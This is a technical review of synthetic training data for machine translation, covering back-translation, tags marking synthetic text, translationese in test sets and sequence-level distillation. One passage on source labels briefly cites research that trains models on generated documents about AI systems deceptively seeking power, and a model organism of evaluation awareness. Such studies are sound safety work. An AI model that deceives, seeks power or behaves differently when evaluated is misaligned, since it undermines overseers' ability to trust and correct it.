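The rule-based system produced the most varied Basque, but training on its output gave one of the weaker final systems. The LSTM had the least varied output and the lowest BLEU score of the four, yet training on its output gave the second-best final system. In this experiment, neither lexical diversity nor measured quality predicted which synthetic data worked best.

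Combining all four gave the highest score but used four times as much data. To control for size, Soto and colleagues selected one of the four translations for each Spanish sentence, favouring word sequences found in a sample of clinical text, and repeated this selection four times. This scored only 24.6, so the mixture's advantage doesn't come from its size alone. In a second experiment, on German-to-English biomedical text, the mixture scored no higher than Transformer output alone (42.7 against 42.8).

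They also tried weighting the selection by both quality and lexical diversity. This raised the German score from 43.5 to 44.0 but did not help for Basque. It also shifted the selection heavily towards the Transformer system, which then supplied 87% of the Basque and 93% of the German sentences. The German improvement may therefore have more to do with accuracy than with diversity.

### Back-translation in 2025 and 2026

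Recent projects use back-translation mainly for languages with little parallel text. Developers could instead continue a language model's pretraining on the same natural sentences without translating them. Bathla and colleagues compared the two methods on 40,000 English and 40,000 Odia or Swahili sentences, using the same 1,000 real sentence pairs for both. When beam search generated the synthetic source sentences, back-translation scored better on 15 of 16 measures. For English to Odia, continued pretraining reached a ChrF++ score of 34.2, about 11 points lower than back-translation.

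Their procedure uses one model to translate in both directions. After each update on real pairs, the model is trained for four updates on back-translated pairs, generating new sources each time. The sources therefore change as the model improves, whereas earlier projects usually generated the corpus once and left it unchanged.

Alastruey and colleagues at Meta sought variety mainly by drawing text from different sources. They took sentences in more than 2,000 languages from web pages and PDF documents. To cover more subjects, they also translated educational English text forwards into other languages. They translated with NLLB, Meta's earlier model for 200 languages, and with a Llama model they had trained for many more. The NLLB team had also mixed output from neural and statistical systems, as Soto and colleagues did.

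Much of the effort went into removing bad pairs. The team dropped sentences whose language they couldn't identify with confidence, used embeddings to compare the meaning of each sentence with that of its translation, and checked for repetition or copying. By their most detailed count, about 230 million of 400 million sentences remained. A stricter similarity threshold helped for well-resourced languages, while a medium one usually worked best for the others. This kind of filtering makes the pairs more accurate, but it may also make them more regular by removing good translations that are unusually free.

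The best amount of back-translated data depended on the language. The table shows ChrF++ scores for translation into English as the share of back-translated data in training grows.

| Share of back-translated data | 0% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From high-resource languages | 57.0 | 59.7 | 60.1 | 60.5 | 60.7 |
| From very low-resource languages | 38.2 | 39.7 | 41.1 | 40.8 | 39.9 |

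For the languages with the least data, the benefit peaked at a share of about 20%. Translation systems are weakest in these languages, so errors in the synthetic text probably begin to outweigh the value of adding more.

Some languages don't have enough natural text to back-translate. *TopXGen* (Zebaze, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) used a language model to write the target text as well. Gemma 3 was given topics from a list of 67,573 drawn from Wikipedia and wrote paragraphs in ten languages, including Hausa, Nepali and Basque. Paragraphs that overlapped too much with earlier ones were discarded. NLLB then translated the sentences into English with beam search, so the variety had to come from the target text.

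More varied targets helped. When Zebaze and colleagues cut the list of topics to 509, a small Llama model's score for translation into Sundanese fell from 18.2 to 17.0 BLEU. Generating text at a temperature of 1.0 led to final models that scored up to 3 BLEU higher than those trained on text generated at 0 or 0.5, but temperatures of 1.5 and above produced invented words that mixed several scripts.

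The method lacks the main safeguard of back-translation, which is that the forward model learns to produce sentences that people wrote. When the generated data and the professional translations were compared using the same small number of pairs, the generated data wasn't consistently better. Its advantage came from quantity, since the full set was about a hundred times larger, and the model trained on it scored at least 3 BLEU higher than with either of the small professional sets.

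Google moved further from back-translation with its TranslateGemma models. According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash produces the synthetic training data by forward translation. The developers first sort source text by length and sample from each group to keep the lengths varied. For each selected sentence, they generate 128 translations with Gemini and use an automatic quality score to choose one good translation. The training targets exclude the other candidates and any variety they contain.

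## Tags for synthetic text and the dispute over test sets

*Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* attributes the gains from sampling and added noise to the variety of the synthetic source sentences. But noise also makes synthetic sentences easy to recognise, so a model might learn from them without treating them as normal input.

### A tag in place of noise

Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019), in *Tagged Back-Translation*, tested whether the model's ability to recognize synthetic text could alone explain the gain from noise. They put a single reserved token, called a tag, in front of every synthetic source sentence and left the sentence unchanged. They did not tag real pairs or the sentences that the finished system had to translate.

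The English-to-German experiments used 5 million real sentence pairs and 24 million back-translated ones. The table gives average BLEU scores on the news tests from 2013 to 2018.

| Training data | Average BLEU |
|---|---|
| Real pairs only | 32.1 |
| With unmarked synthetic pairs | 33.1 |
| With noised synthetic pairs | 34.7 |
| With synthetic sources shuffled but no words deleted | 34.6 |
| With tagged synthetic pairs | 34.8 |
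| With tagged and noised synthetic pairs | 34.5 |

The last four scores are too close to rank, but adding a tag gave the same gain as adding noise without damaging the source sentences, which matters when data is scarcer. For English to Romanian, with 600,000 real pairs, unmarked back-translation scored 32.6. Noise lowered this to 32.0, and a tag raised it to 33.0. For English to French, with 41 million real pairs, unmarked back-translation lowered the score from 32.8 to 29.2, while tagged back-translation raised it to 34.1.

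To see how a tag can do this, let w(x) be the probability that a training pair with source x is synthetic. A model without tags learns a blend of the two kinds of pair:

p(y | x) = w(x) · p_synthetic(y | x) + (1 − w(x)) · p_real(y | x).

Suppose the German changes the word order of a certain English construction in 50% of real pairs but only 20% of synthetic ones, because the machine's English copied the German order. If nothing in the English indicates its origin, w is 24/29, or 0.83, and the model changes the order only about 25% of the time. With tags, w is 0 for every untagged sentence, so the model changes the order in 50% of them.

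The same weights process tagged and untagged pairs, so what the model learns about German vocabulary and grammar from tagged pairs also helps with untagged input. Caswell and colleagues found signs that the model treats the two kinds of pair differently in its attention, the weight it gives each source token as it writes. After training on unmarked synthetic pairs, attention closely followed the source sentence, which suggests word-for-word translation. When the synthetic pairs were marked with a tag or noise, attention was more spread out. The tag received more than five times an even share of attention.

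### Variety or recognition

Caswell and colleagues' English-to-German experiments distinguish between two explanations of why noise helps. If it helps by making the sources more varied or the German harder to predict, it should help regardless of what else is in the training data. If it helps by marking sentences as synthetic, it should help only when the real sentences have no noise and nothing else marks the synthetic ones.

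| Change to the training data | Expected from variety or difficulty | Expected from marking | Average BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on synthetic pairs, no real pairs | Gain | No gain | 31.2 → 30.3 |
| Noise on synthetic pairs that already have a tag | Gain | No gain | 34.8 → 34.5 |
| Noise on both synthetic and real pairs | Gain | No gain | 33.1 → 32.1 |
| Tag on synthetic pairs when all pairs have noise | No gain | Gain | 32.1 → 33.5 |

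All four results support marking. Noise also destroys less information than one might expect. A model trained only on real pairs with noised English scored 25.6 on the 2017 test, compared with 28.1 without noise, even though its training data contained no well-formed English sentences.

Sampling may work differently from noise, since only sampling adds new wordings. Caswell and colleagues didn't train on sampled sources. Their best English-to-French scores were 1.1 to 1.7 BLEU below those that *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* reported with sampling. They suspected a flaw in their setup, but also said that sampling might work better with so much data.

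Synthetic text may be recognisable even without a tag. Bogoychev and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a French-to-English model on synthetic pairs only, about half of them forward translations and half back-translations. The model had to begin each translation with a label for the sentence's original language. Although the source sentences had no tags, the model labelled 83% of the training sentences correctly.

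On news tests, the model correctly labelled 89% of the sentences originally written in French but only 49% of those that people had translated into French, an average of 69%. No machine had translated the test sentences, so machine translation errors can't explain why this is above chance. The model must have picked up features that human and machine translations share, or differences in topic between French and English news.

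This experiment trained the model to tell synthetic text from natural text, and an ordinary translation model may not fully use the same clues. If it did, w(x) would already be close to 0 for natural sentences, and a tag would hardly have added 1.7 BLEU to Caswell and colleagues' German system. Bogoychev and Sennrich also generated their synthetic text by sampling, and the resulting errors probably make it easier to recognise than beam search output. Sampling could therefore help partly because these errors mark the text as synthetic, as a tag does.

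### The charge against the test sets

Most of these scores come from the news tests of WMT, an annual translation competition. From 2014 to 2018, half of the sentences in its English-German tests were originally written in English and half in German. For the half written in German, a system translating into German received a human translation as input, and the original German served as the reference. Back-translated training pairs also have a translated source and an original target.

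Users mostly want to translate original text. If back-translation improved only the translation of text that was itself translated, its reported gains would largely be an artefact of the test sets. *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (2019) gave reasons to suspect this. It rescored 17 translation directions separately for original and translated input. Human raters gave higher scores when the input was a translation, and systems ranked differently on the two kinds of input.

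Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation*, confirmed the pattern using BLEU scores. They compared systems trained with and without back-translation in four translation directions. Back-translation raised the score by 5.7 to 10.1 points on translated input, but its effect on original input ranged from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 0.6.

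### Professional translators' ratings

Edunov and colleagues then checked whether back-translation systems have a special advantage on translated input. They took original sentences with their human translations and had professionals translate those translations back into the source language. Each input then had an original and a translated version, both with the same reference. For English to German, using the translated version raised the back-translation system's score by 6.9 BLEU and the score of the system trained only on real pairs by 6.0. In all four translation directions, the two increases were within one BLEU point of each other.

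Translated input was thus easier for both systems. But some of the increase probably occurred because the translators worked from the reference and may have kept close to its wording.

The team also had professional translators rate the output for correctness and completeness, without telling them which system had produced it. The table shows the effect of adding back-translated data. The ratings are in standard deviations, adjusted for how strict each rater was.

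| Direction | BLEU, original input | BLEU, translated input | Rating, original input | Rating, translated input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | −1.4 | +7.6 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| German to English | −1.7 | +5.7 | +0.10 | +0.07 |
| English to Russian | +0.6 | +10.1 | +0.31 | +0.10 |
| Russian to English | −2.6 | +8.5 | +0.25 | +0.09 |

The translators preferred the back-translation systems on both kinds of input. Their preference was stronger on original text, the opposite of what the charge implies. Native speakers who saw the two outputs without the source also found the back-translation systems' output more fluent. They preferred it in 50 cases for English to German, compared with 33 for the other system, and in 37 cases compared with 21 for English to Russian.

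The team worked at Facebook and was partly judging its own competition systems, so the independent ratings by Bogoychev and Sennrich are a useful check. Four native English speakers rated translations from French on scales from 1 to 5.

| System | Fluency, original input | Fluency, translated input | Adequacy, original input | Adequacy, translated input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real pairs only | 3.87 | 3.96 | 4.18 | 4.05 |
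| With back-translation | 4.05 | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.14 |
| With forward translation | 3.60 | 3.70 | 4.10 | 3.98 |

Back-translation again improved fluency on both kinds of input, but on original text it didn't improve adequacy, or how much of the meaning a translation preserves. Forward translation produced the least fluent output, even though it had the highest BLEU score of the three on original text in five of six test years. The raters agreed only weakly, so small differences in their ratings mean little.

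### Why BLEU missed the improvement

When the input is original text, the reference is a human translation, so it has features typical of translated language. If the reference translates *Opferzahlen* as "number of victims", to use Freitag and colleagues' example, a system that writes the more natural "death toll" gets no credit for it.

Edunov and colleagues tested this explanation by having both English-to-German systems translate 76 million news sentences and training a language model on each system's output. On human-translated German, the two language models had almost the same perplexity, 37.2 without back-translation and 36.8 with it. On original German, perplexity was 82.2 without back-translation and 57.4 with it. Back-translation had therefore brought the output closer to original German but hardly any closer to the translated German in the references. That change can raise BLEU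 only on the half of the test set where the references are original German.

Riley, Caswell and colleagues (2019), in *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT*, deliberately produced the same mismatch. They trained a classifier to tell original French from translated French, then tagged real English-French pairs by how it classified the French side. The resulting system could write in either a translated or a natural style. On original English input, the translated style scored 44.6 BLEU and the natural style 41.5. But raters judged the natural style more fluent more often than the reverse (31% against 24%, with the rest ties), and its adequacy was at least as good.

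Human and BLEU rankings also differed in competitions. In 2018, the English-to-German system from *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* came first in the human evaluation but sixth by BLEU. In 2019, a system that relied on large-scale back-translation came first in the human evaluation but eighth by BLEU.

Topic also explains some of the difference between the two halves. For French to English, back-translated data and the half of the test with translated French input both start from English news. To separate topic from style, Bogoychev and Sennrich took English test sentences that people had translated into French and machine-translated them back into English. The resulting text had the topics of English news but the style of a translation. A language model trained on original English news had a perplexity of 98.0 on this text, and one trained on machine translations of French news had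 99.7. The similar scores suggest that topic and style both matter.

### What the tag tells a model

Marie, Rubino and Fujita (2020) connected the two disputes in *Tagged Back-translation Revisited* by testing tags separately on original and translated input. They added 25 million back-translated sentences, generated with beam search, to 5 million real pairs for German and 33 million for French. The table shows changes in BLEU compared with a system trained only on real pairs.

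| Test | Original input, no tag | Original input, tag | Translated input, no tag | Translated input, tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2018 | −5.9 | +0.8 | +3.8 | +4.3 |
| German to English, 2018 | −1.0 | 0.0 | +10.4 | +7.0 |
| English to French, 2014 | −12.1 | +1.5 | +6.1 | +3.0 |
| French to English, 2014 | −4.7 | 0.0 | +5.6 | +2.5 |

Without tags, back-translation lowered the BLEU score on original input in all 32 combinations of test and direction. With tags, the changes ranged from −1.0 to +1.5. Marie and colleagues collected no human ratings, but BLEU's bias toward translated wording seems too weak to explain a 12-point loss, since Edunov and colleagues' systems lost at most 2.6. Training on untagged beam search output therefore probably does make translations somewhat worse. Edunov and colleagues' English-to-German system learned from sampled text, which may be easier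 for a model to distinguish from human text.

Marie and colleagues also put the tag in front of test sentences. This lowered scores on original input by 2.0 to 11.1 points but raised them on translated input in six of eight cases. They concluded that the tag helps a model identify translated text.

Riley and colleagues read the same pattern differently. In back-translated pairs, the source is a translation and the target is original writing, so a model could learn to associate the tag with either. Their classifier tags depended only on the target side and still changed the scores on the two halves of the test in opposite directions. The tag may therefore work largely as a signal to write like an original author. These readings are hard to decide between because parallel data with original text on both sides doesn't exist.

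The conflict between original and translated input disappears when real data is scarce. Marie and colleagues found that, with 200,000 real pairs and a million synthetic ones, untagged back-translation improved every score on both kinds of input. Adding the tag raised scores for original input by one to two points on average in three of the four directions, far less than with plentiful data.

### Tests and tags since 2019

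WMT changed its news tests in 2019 so that all the input was original text. Translated input is still a problem in the evaluation of language models. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* notes that translated test sets are easier than native ones and inflate scores on multilingual benchmarks.

Tags spread quickly among translation developers. *The USYD-JD Speech Translation System for IWSLT 2021* (2021) describes a Swahili-to-English system whose developers adopted tags to improve results on original input and gained 1.9 BLEU. *Tag-less Back-Translation* (2019) instead separated the data by training first on synthetic pairs and then on real ones. This worked better than tags in its experiments, which fits the view that a model benefits from any clear separation.

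The largest test is in *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the report on Meta's NLLB model. Besides human translations and public parallel data, the training set had three secondary sources: sentence pairs mined from the web, back-translations by a neural model, and back-translations by phrase-based systems. The team compared training with no tags, with one tag for all three sources, and with a separate tag for each. The table gives ChrF++ scores.

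| Tags | From English, all | From English, very low-resource | Into English, all | Into English, very low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 31.9 | 54.8 | 48.4 |
| One | 44.0 | 34.2 | 55.5 | 50.5 |
| Separate | 44.2 | 34.0 | 55.9 | 50.9 |

Adding one tag brought most of the benefit. A gain of half a point was often noticeable in the team's human evaluations, so the improvement from one tag is meaningful, but the further improvement from separate tags is marginal. Languages with very little data gained the most. This differs from Marie and colleagues' low-resource result, perhaps because the secondary data was more mixed and a single model had to learn every language.

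Tags don't always help. For translation from Bemba, a Zambian language, *Bemba Speech Translation* (2025) filtered 85,000 back-translated segments down to 20,000 and then got slightly better results without the tag, which it attributes to the filtering. With so few synthetic sentences left, a tag may have had little harm to prevent.

### Source labels in language-model training

Developers of language models have tried a similar method in pretraining, but their labels mostly identify a document's website, topic or quality rather than whether it is synthetic. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts the website's domain name in front of each document for the first 90% of training and omits it for the last 10%. The final stage is necessary because models trained only on labelled documents perform worse when the label is missing. Back-translation avoids this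 problem because the real pairs have no tag.

The benefit depends on how specific the labels are. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), models trained with detailed labels needed 60 billion tokens to match the test results of ordinary training on 100 billion. Coarse labels made no noticeable difference. Labeling text only as "human" or "synthetic" is very coarse, so it might do little to speed up pretraining. It could still limit the spread of unwanted habits, but these experiments didn't measure that.

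*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels can also lower performance on some tasks. It used text generated from artificial grammars, so the researchers knew exactly what each label revealed. One plausible reason for the drop is that a model that has relied on labels gets less practice at inferring the same information from the text.

Researchers sometimes label synthetic text explicitly when they fine-tune a model on generated documents to teach it invented facts or behaviours. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that two earlier projects put a fixed marker before each generated document, but it does not use one. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) goes further and builds its documents around a special "quarantine" token. Some of these documents are about AI systems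 deceptively seeking power. The documents' background describes the token as a means of control during training.

All these methods require knowing where the text came from. Developers who generate their own data know this, but web text usually has no record of its origin, as *SynthSentry* (2026) points out. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) therefore trains a detector to estimate each document's origin and weights the training samples accordingly.

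Even a correct label doesn't show whether a document is worth training on. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (Armstrong, 2026), a detector could distinguish generated text about financial risk from human text almost perfectly. Armstrong selected generated examples for three rounds of retraining, either by source or by a score from a separate reference model. Neither criterion was enough to predict how later models would turn out.

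## Training on simplified target sentences

In back-translation, the regularity of machine text is a side effect that developers often try to limit. Developers of small or very fast translation systems instead produce regular text on purpose and use it as the target side of the training data, because these systems learn better from simplified translations than from human ones.

### Sequence-level distillation

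Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, which is usually larger. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, introduced a version for whole sentences:

1. Train the teacher on human sentence pairs.
2. Have the teacher translate the source side of those pairs with beam search.
3. Train the student on the original sources and the teacher's translations.

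The resulting pairs have the same form as in forward translation, except that a human translation already exists and the developers set it aside.

Ideally, the student would match the teacher's probability q(t | s) for every possible translation t of a source s, by minimising −Σ q(t | s) log p(t | s), where p is the student's probability. That sum has too many terms to compute. Kim and Rush therefore treated the teacher's beam search output ŷ as if it had all the probability, which leaves −log p(ŷ | s). *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation in translation, calls this hard distillation. In soft distillation, the student learns the teacher's probabilities for each word.

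Kim and Rush tested the method on English to German with a teacher of 221 million parameters and a student of 84 million.

| Model | BLEU, greedy search | BLEU, beam search | Probability of the greedy output | Perplexity on human translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 17.7 | 19.5 | 1.3% | 6.7 |
| Student, human targets | 14.7 | 17.6 | 0.9% | 8.2 |
| Student, teacher's targets | 18.9 | 19.0 | 16.9% | 22.7 |

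The distilled student translated almost as well as its teacher. It also no longer needed beam search, so it could translate about ten times as fast. Kim and Rush suggest that a small model wastes capacity modeling every possible translation and does better when it concentrates on one. Although the distilled student's translations were better, its perplexity on human translations was almost three times as high, meaning it gave far less probability to the other ways a person might translate the sentence.

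Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, reproduced this trade-off in a simulation. Their data formed eight clusters of points, and the student model could represent only one. When it learned directly from the data, it placed its cluster in the middle, where there was almost no data. When it learned from a teacher that produced points almost entirely from its most probable region, it produced realistic points but missed most of the clusters. A language model with 135 million parameters showed the same pattern when it learned from one with 360 million.

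### Models that write all words at once

Distillation matters most for non-autoregressive models, which predict all the words of a translation at the same time. Gu, Bradbury and colleagues (2017), in *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation*, built one that was about 15 times as fast as an ordinary model with beam search. It computes

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x) · … · p(yₘ | x),

so each word depends on the source x but not on the other words of the translation.

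Choosing each word independently can cause errors when a source has several good translations. Suppose human translators render "Thank you" as *Danke schön* 40% of the time, *Vielen Dank* 35% and *Besten Dank* 25%. The most likely first word is *Danke*, at 40%, and the most likely second word is *Dank*, at 60%. A model that picks the most likely word in each position writes *Danke Dank*, which mixes two good translations. An ordinary model that has already written *Danke* would continue with *schön*.

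If a teacher model always outputs *Danke schön*, the problem disappears. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, training on a teacher's translations raised the BLEU score by around 5 points.

### Measuring what the teacher removes

In *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation*, Zhou, Gu and Neubig (2019) tested whether distillation helps because it removes alternative translations. They paired English sentences from Europarl with their German, Spanish and French translations, and gave the models no indication of which language to write. An ordinary model trained on this corpus nearly always wrote each sentence in one language, while a non-autoregressive model mixed languages within sentences.

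They then made two smaller corpora, each with one translation per English sentence. One used a randomly chosen human translation, and the other used the ordinary model's output. Non-autoregressive models trained on either corpus kept to one language more often, especially those trained on the ordinary model's output. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the ordinary model chose languages systematically, for example by translating similar sentences into the same language.

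To measure the difference, they ran an alignment program on each corpus, then calculated

C(d) = (1/|V|) Σₓ H(y | x),

where V is the source vocabulary and H(y | x) is the entropy of the target words linked to source word x. Every source word counts equally, so common words don't dominate the average. Zhou and colleagues call C(d) complexity, but it measures regularity, and lower values mean more regular data.

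| Targets for the English sentences | C(d) |
|---|---|
| All three human translations | 3.67 |
| One human translation, chosen at random | 3.30 |
| Teacher's translation | 2.64 |
| Human German only | 3.12 |
| Human French only | 2.89 |
| Human Spanish only | 2.81 |

Random selection keeps the same mix of languages, so the drop from 3.67 to 3.30 probably comes from having a third as many pairs, which leaves fewer recorded translations of each word. The fairer comparison is between 3.30 and 2.64. The teacher's translations were also more regular than human translations into any single language, so the teacher seems to have narrowed the choice of words within each language as well as keeping to one language per sentence.

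A corpus that gave every source word the same translation would have a C(d) of 0 and be useless, so Zhou and colleagues added a measure of faithfulness:

F(d) = (1/|V|) Σₓ Σᵧ p_real(y | x) log [p_real(y | x) / p_d(y | x)].

This is the average distance between the word translations in the human data and those in corpus d. It is 0 when they are identical and rises as the corpus becomes less faithful.

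### Matching the data to the student

Zhou and colleagues then trained four ordinary English-to-German teachers, with 16, 37, 65 and 218 million parameters. BLEU scores rose with size, from 23.3 to 28.2. The larger teachers' translations were more faithful to the human data but less regular, and they changed the word order more. The team trained seven non-autoregressive students on each teacher's translations and on the human translations.

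Weaker students did best with simpler training data. The weakest, a basic model that writes the whole translation in one pass, scored 11.4 BLEU with human targets and 19.5 with translations by the 65-million-parameter teacher, but did best with those of the 37-million-parameter teacher. FlowSeq, the next weakest, scored 18.6 with human targets and 22 with the 37-million-parameter teacher's translations, which was higher than its score with the 65-million-parameter teacher's. The Levenshtein Transformer, which revises its output by inserting and deleting words, scored 25.2 with human targets and 26.9 with the 65-million-parameter teacher's translations, and did best with those of the largest teacher.

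The strong student may have learned most from the largest teacher simply because that teacher made the fewest mistakes. But accuracy can't explain why weak students learned more from a worse translator, so their results are better evidence that training data should match a student's capacity.

Two further experiments changed the data without changing the size of the teacher. In the first, the team repeatedly trained a new teacher on the previous one's translations. After six rounds, the data was more regular and less faithful, and the weakest student had gained about 2 BLEU. In the second, they chose whichever of the teacher's three best candidates was closest to the human translation. This hardly changed C(d) but made the data slightly more faithful, and the Levenshtein Transformer gained 0.4 BLEU. Strong students may therefore benefit from faithful data rather than from irregularity itself.

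Larger teachers don't always produce less regular data. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Lexical Choice in Non-Autoregressive Translation*, measured C(d), where lower values mean more regular data, for Japanese to English. They got 3.92 for human translations, 2.80 for a medium-sized teacher's and 2.47 for a large teacher's.

### Word choice and word order

A teacher model's translations are more regular in both word choice and word order. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Distilled Data Complexity Impact the Quality and Confidence*, tried to separate the effects of the two. They rearranged the English words in an English-German corpus, including the test set, to match the order of the German. Distillation raised a Levenshtein Transformer's score from 24.2 to 26.6 BLEU on the original corpus but lowered it from 30.0 to 29.4 on the rearranged one.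 Distillation seems to help largely by making it easier to learn which source word corresponds to which target word.

For German to English, a teacher model produced 32 candidate translations of each sentence, and several training sets were built from these candidates. The sets were about equally faithful to the human translations. In the table, a higher order score means a translation stays closer to the word order of the source. Word variety is an average entropy like C(d), but on a different scale. Mask-Predict is another non-autoregressive model, which repeatedly replaces the words to which it assigns the lowest probability.

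| Targets | Order score | Word variety | BLEU, Mask-Predict | BLEU, Levenshtein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.46 | 0.36 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Ordinary distillation | 0.55 | 0.18 | 29.6 | 30.6 |
| Candidates the teacher finds probable | 0.55 | 0.17 | 29.5 | 30.6 |
| Candidates close to the source order | 0.61 | 0.19 | 28.8 | 29.6 |

Choosing candidates close to the source word order made the results worse. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the slightly greater word variety, which they think outweighed the benefit of simpler word order. But the variety rose by only 0.02, and the experiment doesn't rule out the possibility that sentences following German word order too closely are just bad English.

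The evidence is clearer that distillation makes models more confident. It raised the average probability that Mask-Predict gave to its own words from 74% to 87%, while accuracy rose only from 64% to 65%, leaving the model badly overconfident. The Levenshtein Transformer had been underconfident, with an average probability of 53% and an accuracy of 67%. Distillation brought these closer together, at 71% and 66%. In both models, confidence depended mainly on word variety, and making the word order more regular didn't raise it.

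### The cost in rare words

When a teacher model mistranslates a rare word, it passes the mistake on to the student. In an example from Ding and colleagues, the Chinese name for the English town of Newmarket occurs three times in their Chinese-English corpus. The human translators wrote "Newmarket" each time, but the teacher produced "Newmargot", "Newmarquette" and "Newmarquite", so the student's training data never included the correct name.

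Ding and colleagues measured such errors by giving Mask-Predict single source words and recording the probability of the correct translation, which they identified with a word alignment program. The table shows their English-to-German results. The first two accuracy figures in the top row come from their follow-up paper, *Rejuvenating Low-Frequency Words* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2021).

| Training targets | BLEU | Accuracy, common words | Accuracy, rare words | Rare words in output |
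|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 24.6 | 75.9% | 72.5% | 10.3% |
| Teacher's | 27.0 | 82.4% | 68.4% | 7.6% |
| Teacher's, with guidance from human data | 27.8 | – | 72.4% | 9.8% |

Distillation improved the translation of common words but harmed that of rare ones. BLEU still rose because it gives rare words little weight. People who checked 50 Chinese-English translations also found that 30% of content words were mistranslated with distillation, compared with 34% without it, so the loss on rare words didn't cancel the overall gain.

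The guidance in the last row is an extra loss during the first half of training. It pulls the student's word choices towards those in the human data and those of an identical model trained on that data. This restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. Mixing human and distilled pairs raised BLEU from 27.0 to 27.2, and adding tags to tell them apart raised it to 27.4.

Ordinary student models, which generate one word at a time, also become less accurate on rare words. Training a medium-sized model with a strong teacher raised its BLEU score from 27.3 to 27.8 but lowered its accuracy on rare words from 72.5% to 68.4%.

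Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, found other faults in ordinary students. The students translated better than models of the same size trained on human targets, but were on average 31% more likely to get stuck repeating a phrase, such as *in der Regel in der Regel*. The increase varied widely and was absent for Polish to English. Of the training translations each model reproduced exactly, the students could complete a 57% higher share from only part of the source. Briefly fine-tuning the teacher on its cleanest data before distillation cut the repetition by more than half without much effect on BLEU.

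Distillation also filters out bad data. In Dankers and Raunak's experiments, the student models' translations of poorly matched sentence pairs scored higher than their teachers' on an automatic quality metric. Some of the variety in human parallel data is error, and student models translate better when they don't learn it.

### Synthetic targets and synthetic sources

A student model trained on distilled targets has no examples of when to write the words those targets lack, so its own output also becomes less varied, as the fall in rare words from 10.3% to 7.6% shows. A word missing from a back-translated source has a smaller effect, because it only reduces the model's training in reading that word.

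Ding and colleagues (2021) compared the two arrangements on the same English-German pairs. They replaced either the German or the English with machine translations, then measured how many rare words on each side an alignment program could link to a word on the other.

| Data | Rare source words linked | Rare target words linked |
|---|---|---|
| Human on both sides | 66.4% | 72.3% |
| Synthetic targets | 73.4% | 69.9% |
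| Synthetic sources | 61.2% | 82.9% |

Each kind of synthetic data made rare words on the human-written side easier to link to words in the other language, and rare words on the machine-generated side harder to link. Adding pairs with synthetic sources to the distilled data raised the share of rare words in Mask-Predict's output from 7.6% to 9.7%.

The best decoding method also depends on whether the source or target side is synthetic. Zhou and colleagues used the 65-million-parameter teacher to translate the training data with four decoding methods, then trained their weakest student on each version.

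| Teacher's decoding method | C(d) | F(d) | Student's BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted sampling | 3.62 | 3.35 | 6.6 |
| Sampling from the ten likeliest tokens | 2.41 | 2.93 | 14.6 |
| Greedy search | 1.96 | 2.96 | 18.9 |
| Beam search | 1.90 | 2.95 | 19.5 |

*Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* ranked the same four methods in the reverse order for generating synthetic source sentences. The reversal is partly due to the student model, which generates all words at once and so handles alternative translations especially badly. Sampling errors also do more harm in target sentences than in source sentences.

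### Small language models and long solutions

Developers of language models often train small models on step-by-step solutions written by large ones. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) compares training on short solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems with training on long solutions that contain more reflection. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests for some of the models trained in the study, all from the Qwen2.5 family.

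| Student's parameters | Short solutions | Long solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.5 | 14.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 34.2 | 27.0 |
| 3 billion | 43.4 | 40.3 |
| 7 billion | 47.2 | 48.9 |
| 32 billion | 59.3 | 73.0 |

The smallest student models also learned more from a 3-billion-parameter teacher than from a 72-billion-parameter one. Training the 3-billion-parameter student on a mixture of one long solution to every four short ones raised its score to 45.9, higher than training on either kind alone.

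This resembles Zhou and colleagues' result, but the data is simpler in a different sense. Zhou and colleagues' simpler translations were more regular, with fewer alternatives for each source word, while Li and colleagues' simpler solutions were less complex, in that they were shorter and less elaborate.

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) compared student models before and after distillation, which Li and colleagues had not done. Most students were worse after distillation, so the earlier experiment had largely compared how much distillation harmed them.

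Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers did far better than the students. Where distillation helped, they saw signs that the smallest students did better with the smaller teacher on 8 of 11 tasks, but signs that they did better with short solutions on only 2 of 10. Most results came from single training runs, and neither pattern held up when they repeated four tasks with different random seeds. When one teacher was much better than the other, its students did as well as the other's or better, mainly because it supplied more correct solutions.

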